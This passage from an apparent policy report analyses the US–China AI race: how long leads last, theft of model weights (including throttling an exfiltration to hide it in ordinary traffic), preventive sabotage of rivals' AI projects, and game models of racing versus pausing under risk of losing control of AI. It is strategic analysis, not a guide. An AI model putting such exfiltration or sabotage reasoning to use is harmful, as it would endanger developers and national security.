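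Elbaum proposes a compromise: the American armed forces would get each important model months before the public does. He worries that a rival can distil a newly released model before the Pentagon has integrated it into its own systems. An executive order already provides for early government access of up to 30 days. If integration takes a year and a rival has a good imitation five months after release, the armed forces would need the model at least seven months before release to finish first. Elbaum argues that even a shorter head start is useful, because developers release new models every four to six months, so a new model will be arriving when a rival has just imitated the last one. A shorter head start therefore helps to preserve a gap advantage but not a threshold advantage.

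### Copying the weights

A rival could obtain the leader's model by stealing its weights. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes stealing them difficult but possible. Copying three terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than seven hours. A thief who limited the transfer to a hundredth of that speed, to hide it among ordinary traffic, would need about 28 days. The thief would then have the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, and could modify the model freely.

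Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a further reason to doubt that anyone can open a very large lead: a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's latest model and continue from there, provided it has the skill to use and improve it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Toner's August 2026 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* for the similar claim that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Delaney notes that if a state can keep stealing model weights deep into an intelligence explosion, a large lead may never appear.

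A rival that can steal each new model five months after its completion is never more than about five months behind. If it steals only one model before the leader repairs its security, it has to improve that model itself or fall behind again.

### How well companies protect their weights

Much of the case for expecting theft rests on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They define five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

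| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading states |
| 5 | The operations to which leading states give top priority |

A state that believed its survival depended on a rival's model would make stealing it a top priority, so only level 5 security would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies are generally placed at level 2 or 3, and they think no quick fix over a few months is likely to bring a company to level 4 or 5. A leader that waits until its model is dangerous before improving its security will therefore probably be exposed to theft during the most valuable months of its lead.

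Later assessments give little reason for more confidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's security standard at the time, which aimed to resist criminals, corporate spies, employees and untargeted campaigns by states. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later, to protect against theft by state-level adversaries. It has since rewritten its policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have made no public commitments about securing their weights, and research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

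Staff may be the weakest point in an AI company's security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that states are trying to recruit insiders at American AI companies and to place their own people there through deceptive applications for remote jobs. RAND recommended giving fewer staff access to the weights, but a company slows its own research if it keeps its researchers away from its models.

As of December 2025, no theft of a leading developer's weights had been publicly confirmed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a state that had copied them would want to keep the theft secret. Other thefts are publicly known. Toner says an intruder extracted details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages in 2023. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large amounts of confidential material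 from Google, much of it about AI chips. In April, Toner told the senators that hackers had recently stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. None of these thieves got a finished model, but what they took could shorten a rival's own development. Some of the most useful research secrets can be stated in a single sentence, which makes them much easier to steal than terabytes of data.

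Nobody knows how long it takes a determined state to steal a model. The chance of getting through a project without a theft depends on both the security and the length of the project. If each month carries the same independent risk, the chances are:

| Monthly risk of theft | No theft in 2 months | No theft in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 79% |
| 5% | 90% | 29% |
| 10% | 81% | 8% |
| 20% | 64% | 0.5% |

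The risks in the table are invented, and in reality the risk in one month is hardly independent of the risk in the next, since a spy who gets in once may stay. Even so, the table suggests that mediocre security may be good enough for a two-month operation but far too weak for a two-year one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that developers may use AI to raise their security enough to stop such attacks reliably, depending on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The leader has an advantage here that it lacks elsewhere, because it can use its newest model to guard that model's own weights, while the thief has to use an older one. But a better model can do little to stop theft by an employee who is authorized to handle the weights.

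### What the copy leaves out

A rival that steals the weights of the leader's model still lacks the leader's computers. Delaney offers a counterpoint to the argument about theft, which is that China's shortage of computing power may keep it uncompetitive even with the same models as the United States. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing leading models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limits on its Chinese competitors, but its claim agrees with Delaney's and Elbaum's. Stealing chip designs wouldn't solve the shortage. Toner points out that a thief also needs a factory able to make the chips, and one Taiwanese company runs most of those.

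How much the rival's shortage of chips matters depends on the task. If the leader's chips can run a million copies of the model at once, a rival with a fifth as many chips can run 200,000. That is enough to find a way into one power company's network, so a leader whose advantage came from crossing that threshold first has lost it. But on tasks where more copies get more done, such as designing weapons or testing new ideas in AI, the leader can still use five times as many copies, and an advantage that comes from staying ahead may survive the theft.

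The same shortage could cause the rival to fall behind again. If we assume, very roughly, that the speed of AI research is proportional to the number of copies doing it, the rival makes as much progress in the six months after the theft as the leader makes in a little over one month. The rival ends those six months nearly five months further behind than it was on the day of the theft, unless it steals again.

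A stolen model also comes without instructions for making the next one. Toner lists the training methods, the practical know-how and the training data as separate secrets. The thief's engineers must work out how to run the model efficiently on whatever chips they have, and how to improve it without knowing exactly how its makers trained it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that this obstacle may shrink, because AI systems can provide some of the expertise. The engineers may be able to use the stolen model itself to work out how to run it.

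A rival who steals the model also doesn't get what the leader gained by using it first. If the leader has spent four months breaking into the rival's networks, it keeps whatever access the rival fails to discover. It also keeps the satellites it has launched and the troops it has trained. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between worlds where catching up is easy and worlds where it is hard, and acknowledges that a model may be easy to copy while the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind it are not. The essay argues that even where copying is quick, letting a rival reach a capability first would create "a meaningful window of vulnerability".

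*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, imagines Chinese spies copying the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, after a fictional American company has decided not to release the model. The company's AI monitoring system notices the transfer, and the United States retaliates with cyber attacks on China's leading AI company. China now has Agent-2 but far fewer chips. The American company trains Agent-2 further every day, so the stolen copy is out of date almost at once, and the company soon uses its own copies to build Agent-3. The theft keeps China competitive but still behind. Because the episode is fiction, it provides no evidence about how long a real theft would take, but it illustrates, as the measured lags can't, that a theft bypasses the leader's decision to keep a model secret and that the leader keeps working afterwards.

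### A theft in month five

Suppose a leader finishes a model in month 0 and uses it to start two projects. Breaking into the rival's weapons laboratories and copying their designs takes 2 months. Building a network of undersea sensors that can track the rival's submarines takes 24 months. The rival steals the model's weights in month 5 and needs another month to get the model running, so it has the model 6 months after the leader. Without the theft, the rival would have developed an equal model in month 12.

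| Month | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finishes the model and starts both projects | Has no equal model |
| 2 | Has copied the weapon designs | |
| 5 | | Steals the weights |
| 6 | | Has the model running |
| 9 | | Has secured its laboratories |
| 24 | Finishes the sensor network | |

The rival steals the model three months too late to protect its designs. Better laboratory security may prevent further losses, but the rival can't undo this one, whereas it could repair a damaged power grid.

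The rival could still counter the sensor network in time. By the timing test, the leader finishes first only if the rival takes more than 18 months to respond after it has the model running. If the rival can produce good decoys and quieter patrol tactics in 12 months, they will be ready in month 18, half a year before the network. If it has to replace its submarines, the leader will probably finish well ahead. Without the theft, the leader would have finished first against any response that took more than 12 months, so stealing the model changes the outcome only if the response takes between 12 and 18 months.

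The rival's shortage of chips could delay its response until after the network is ready. A response that takes 12 months with the leader's computing power might take 20 with the rival's, and would then be ready in month 26, two months after the network. The leader also has 19 months after the theft to improve its model, and may use the improvements to speed up the network or identify the decoys. A second theft would give the rival those improvements too.

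From month 6, the rival can use the same model to break into the leader's laboratories. The leader's advantage in weapon designs then depends on whether it used its six months to repair its own networks. If it didn't, each side may end up with the other's designs.

The leader may not detect the theft, and may then go on planning as though its rival will catch up in month 12. A cautious leader would plan on keeping its lead only for as long as it expects to keep its weights safe, however far ahead its researchers are. A lead of that length can decide a project like copying the designs, provided the gain is still worth having once the rival has caught up. In a project like the sensor network, it gives the leader a head start, and the result then depends on how fast each side can build.

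## How each view changes the case for racing and for preventive attack

A government has to decide how hard to race before it knows what a lead of a few months will be worth. Suppose two countries are building equally powerful AI. One will finish in month 20 and the other in month 22, and either could finish three months sooner by skipping safety tests. If the first to finish wins everything, skipping the tests lets the slower country win, as long as the faster one doesn't skip them too. If winning takes a lead of 18 months, skipping them achieves nothing, because neither the faster country's original two-month lead nor the slower country's new one-month lead is long enough to give an advantage.

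A government that believes in threshold advantages therefore has most reason to race when the race is close. It should also plan in advance how to use the new capability, because the opportunity may last only until its rival catches up. If it is behind, it must either overtake the leader or stop the leader from crossing the threshold. It can't assume it is safe just because the leader's current AI looks harmless, since AI just below the threshold may give the leader almost no advantage.

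A government that believes AI advantage depends on the size of the lead has less to fear from coming second. It mainly needs to stay close, which it can do largely by learning from published research and the leader's models. It can also invest in withstanding and recovering from attacks, so that the leader needs a wider gap to do serious harm. If it is ahead, it gains little from adding a month or two to its lead and shouldn't take large risks to do so.

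A government that believes advantage comes from staying ahead won't always be patient, though. If the leader is about to automate AI research, a two-month lag could become a very wide gap within a year. A follower that expects this has the same motive to strike early as one that believes in thresholds.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

Governments act on these beliefs whether or not they are true. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises in which participants advised the US government on a fictional scenario about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Because the scenario was fictional, the differences came from participants'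 expectations rather than from anything AI had done.

Suppose neither of two countries can get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the other, but country A wrongly believes that whoever finishes first will win. A races, and prepares to bomb B's data centres in case B pulls ahead. B knows this belief is wrong, but it sees A's preparations and moves its AI research to secret underground sites. A takes the secrecy as proof that B is close to finishing, so it attacks, and both countries suffer a war over an advantage that neither could have gained.

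Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will offer a chance of complete dominance. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. If leaders expect a sudden, decisive advantage, they may try to sabotage each other's AI even if he is right. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. As long as Chinese leaders think this way, a small American lead gives them little reason to attack.

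### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the opposite. They think a state will see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its survival, because the rival could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The threatened state will therefore disable the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, in the extreme, by destroying data centres. Each side expects this response, so neither dares to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear states refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

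*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. It recommends making MAIM more stable, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

The threat of sabotage is strongest if advantage comes from crossing a threshold first. A leader four months ahead that loses six months to sabotage falls two months behind. If dominance instead required an 18-month lead, a four-month lead would not be decisive, and the rival would have little reason to risk sabotage.

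One objection is that nobody can say when to attack. Delaney points out that an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a definite event. Even automated AI research would probably start gradually. A leader could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed to justify a war.

This objection is strongest against gap advantages, where the danger grows by degrees. A threshold might provide a clear line, but it would be hard to see from outside. After announcing that GPT-6 Astra might have reached its Critical level, even OpenAI needed 25 days to decide that it had. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer, and would have to guess both how capable the model was and what level of capability would make it dangerous.

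Mazarr expects this uncertainty to produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. He also doubts that the threat of attack is credible, because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. And a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack.

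Delaney offers two replies to the objection about a missing line. First, an ambiguous threat can still deter. NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft or drone must do before a member state shoots it down, but Delaney thinks Russia would intrude more often if it knew nobody would respond. Second, a state can make its limits clear by escalating slowly. China would probably begin with cyber attacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States what it objected to and leave time for negotiation.

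Both replies are more convincing if AI improves slowly. States have long experience of intercepting each other's aircraft but little of attacking data centres to slow AI research, so they would have to learn the limits through experience, which they could do over several years. If a single new model gave the leader a way to disable its rival within weeks, the rival might still be sending warnings when the leader finished.

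Delaney estimates how likely the whole process is by dividing it into three steps:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects superintelligence that only the United States has to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

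Multiplying them gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

which Delaney gives as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by six months or more. As he defines the steps, however, the first two are enough to produce the delay, and the chance of both is 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17 percent, attacks have set the American project back by at least half a year and the United States refuses to give way, which is probably the most dangerous outcome of all.

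The three estimates are Delaney's personal judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give a result of 15 percent, and raising each by ten would give 39 percent. One of his reasons for doubting the second step is that China may expect to follow closely enough to prevent American dominance. If China also believes that advantage comes from the size of a lead rather than from crossing a threshold first, it has no need to attack.

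### When a preventive attack would pay

Sabotage under MAIM is one kind of *preventive attack*, the use of force now to stop an expected shift of power towards a rival. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have studied preventive attack. In their framework, which Clark (2025) describes in *Import AI 430*, a state considers four variables: the kind of shift it expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems.

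A simple inequality shows how the four might combine. Let D be the harm that the rival could do once it was stronger, p the chance that it would do it, e the share of that danger that an attack would remove, and K the expected cost of attacking. An attack pays if

p × e × D > K.

Suppose D is 100, p is 0.3 and e is 0.5. The attack prevents 15 units of expected harm. If it carries a 20 percent risk of a war that would do 100 units of harm, K is 20 and the state should not attack. If its leaders then become convinced that the rival will almost certainly abuse its power, p rises to 0.9 and the benefit to 45. An attack then looks worthwhile, although neither side's AI has changed. But if the leaders believe in gap advantages and expect to stay close, they might put D at only 20. Even with p at 0.9, the benefit would then be 9, which is less than K, and they should not attack.

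The RAND research reaches a similar conclusion about beliefs without this arithmetic. In a passage Clark quotes, it finds that the risk of attack is highest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a problem for people who advise governments, because they may want leaders to understand how powerful AI could become, but a leader who is convinced of it has more reason to attack.

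Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and conclude that a preventive war is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks, which need not lead to a full war.

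Judging by the four variables, a monopolist might be more willing to attack than a state without AGI. A state without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent, probably nuclear-armed, because of a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet. A state that already has AGI knows much better what its rival would gain from it. It may also hope that its AI will make an attack more effective and retaliation less harmful, which would raise e and lower K. But K could still be enormous against another nuclear power.

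The monopolist may also need more time than its lead provides. In the earlier timing example, a leader with a use time of 18 months finished 11 months too late. Sabotage that delayed the rival's AI by 12 months would let the leader finish a month before the rival could respond. Crossing a threshold first therefore doesn't always end the pressure to attack, because a leader that needs years to build its weapons has a reason to keep its rival below the threshold while it builds them.

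A state with the opportunity to strike may not take it, as the United States showed during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. A distinction Delaney makes helps explain this restraint. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would almost certainly win but could still suffer heavy losses, and only an "overwhelming" advantage would let it win with almost none. A leader in AI might likewise decide that dominating its rival wasn't worth the losses, but the rival can't count on this. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise the United States could make beforehand that would still bind it once other countries could no longer put pressure on it.

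### A game of racing and pausing

In the game model by Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it scores 1 and the loser scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states score −C, where C is the harm from catastrophe.

A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the paper derives from surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses causes no catastrophe and can still win later. The capability gap determines each state's chance of winning if both race or both pause, and a state that races alone improves its chance.

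Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. With the values that the paper uses for its main example, a state does best to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

C ≥ 5.2 × W × q − 1,

and to pause even though its rival races if

C ≥ 19.7 × W × q − 1.

Pausing is much harder to justify against a racing rival. If W is 1, so that the winner takes everything, these rules lead to the following outcomes:

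| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Leader's chance 50% | Leader's chance 73% | Leader's chance 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Only the follower races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Both race | Only the follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is 1, a catastrophe is as much worse than a safe loss as a safe loss is worse than a safe win. Two evenly matched states then race, even though each would prefer that both paused. When C is 2, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races if it doesn't. A leader with a 98 percent chance of winning has little reason to take risks, while the follower has little to lose by taking them unless a catastrophe would be far worse than a safe loss.

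A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes pausing more attractive. If W is 0.3 and the two states are evenly matched, a cost of 2 is just enough for each to pause whatever the other does. With the full winner's advantage, the same states might race. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable also makes pausing more attractive. When the model's measure of that uncertainty doubles, the cost at which two evenly matched states can agree to pause falls from about 1.6 to about 0.8.

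W doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so the model in effect assumes a threshold advantage. Someone who thinks the advantage depends on the size of the lead would give W a low value when the states are nearly level, because a narrow win would bring little. The model most often predicts a race when competition is close, so lowering W there removes much of the reason to race. The change matters less if the winner would pull ahead rapidly after finishing.

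The game also ends as soon as one state has superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might continue and build its own, which could change both the best choice and the risk of catastrophe. Modeling this would require specifying how much of its gain the winner would keep once the loser also had superintelligence, which nobody yet knows.

The paper argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new government bodies that study AI safety. These show concern, but they don't measure how much the leaders of either country would risk to win. In another model of the race, published by RAND, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon suggest that states' incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared dangers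 such as misuse and loss of control to its games could create conditions for cooperation. The modellers probably disagree because they use different numbers for the prize and the danger, all of which are guesses.

### Making it matter less who is first

A state can also try to reduce the advantage of reaching AGI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes. It draws on the Cold War, when some changes in strategy made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Mazarr attributes the peace of that period to each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which left neither much to gain by striking first.

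Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. They don't propose trying to win the race or slow it down. In the game, their strategy lowers W for the rival, because a rival that wins the race can do less with its lead. In the timing test, it shortens the American response time. A country that has practised running its power grid by hand might recover in days from an attack that would otherwise disable the grid for months.

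Such preparations are useful on either view. They can raise the threshold a rival has to reach or increase the lead it needs. A country doesn't need to know who is ahead for them to work. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a reason to make them even if no attack comes. He thinks countries are competing over the long term for the benefits of AI minus the harms from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that manages those risks well gains an advantage over one that doesn't.

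Resilience is hard to combine with MAIM, however. According to Delaney, someone who wanted the threat of sabotage to work might build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They might also keep security below the highest level, so that a rival could see what was happening and intervene by cyber attack. The RAND research on preventive attack instead recommends that states disperse and harden their data centres so that no single strike can stop an AI project. A rival that relies on being able to stop the project may attack before the hardening is finished.

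Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is meant to avoid this problem by adding reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. They would also strengthen their societies against AI-assisted attacks and accidents. He admits that the promises would do little by themselves, because the two countries don't trust each other enough. The proposal depends on gradual progress, which he expects. He thinks stability could disappear if crossing a single threshold could let one side strategically defeat the other.

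### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues think an American race to superintelligence would be dangerous because the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI. They see little clear public evidence that China is trying to get there first, but warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing the competition as a race.

They give three reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war: political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyber attacks may not be enough to stop a project, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's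 AI was going through an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be harder to contain if both sides also feared losing the AI race.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster might improve stability, because it would shorten the ambiguous period when neither side knows what the other has. That would be a benefit of racing even if finishing first brought no advantage. But a race also leaves less time for safety research, and ending the ambiguity sooner helps little if nobody can control the resulting AI.

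Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a large lead to work on safety. He assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that an American government with such a lead would use it for safety. They see few signs of this in the Trump administration. They prefer to begin with joint research on AI safety, which they think could succeed even if other agreements failed. This research would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to control it.
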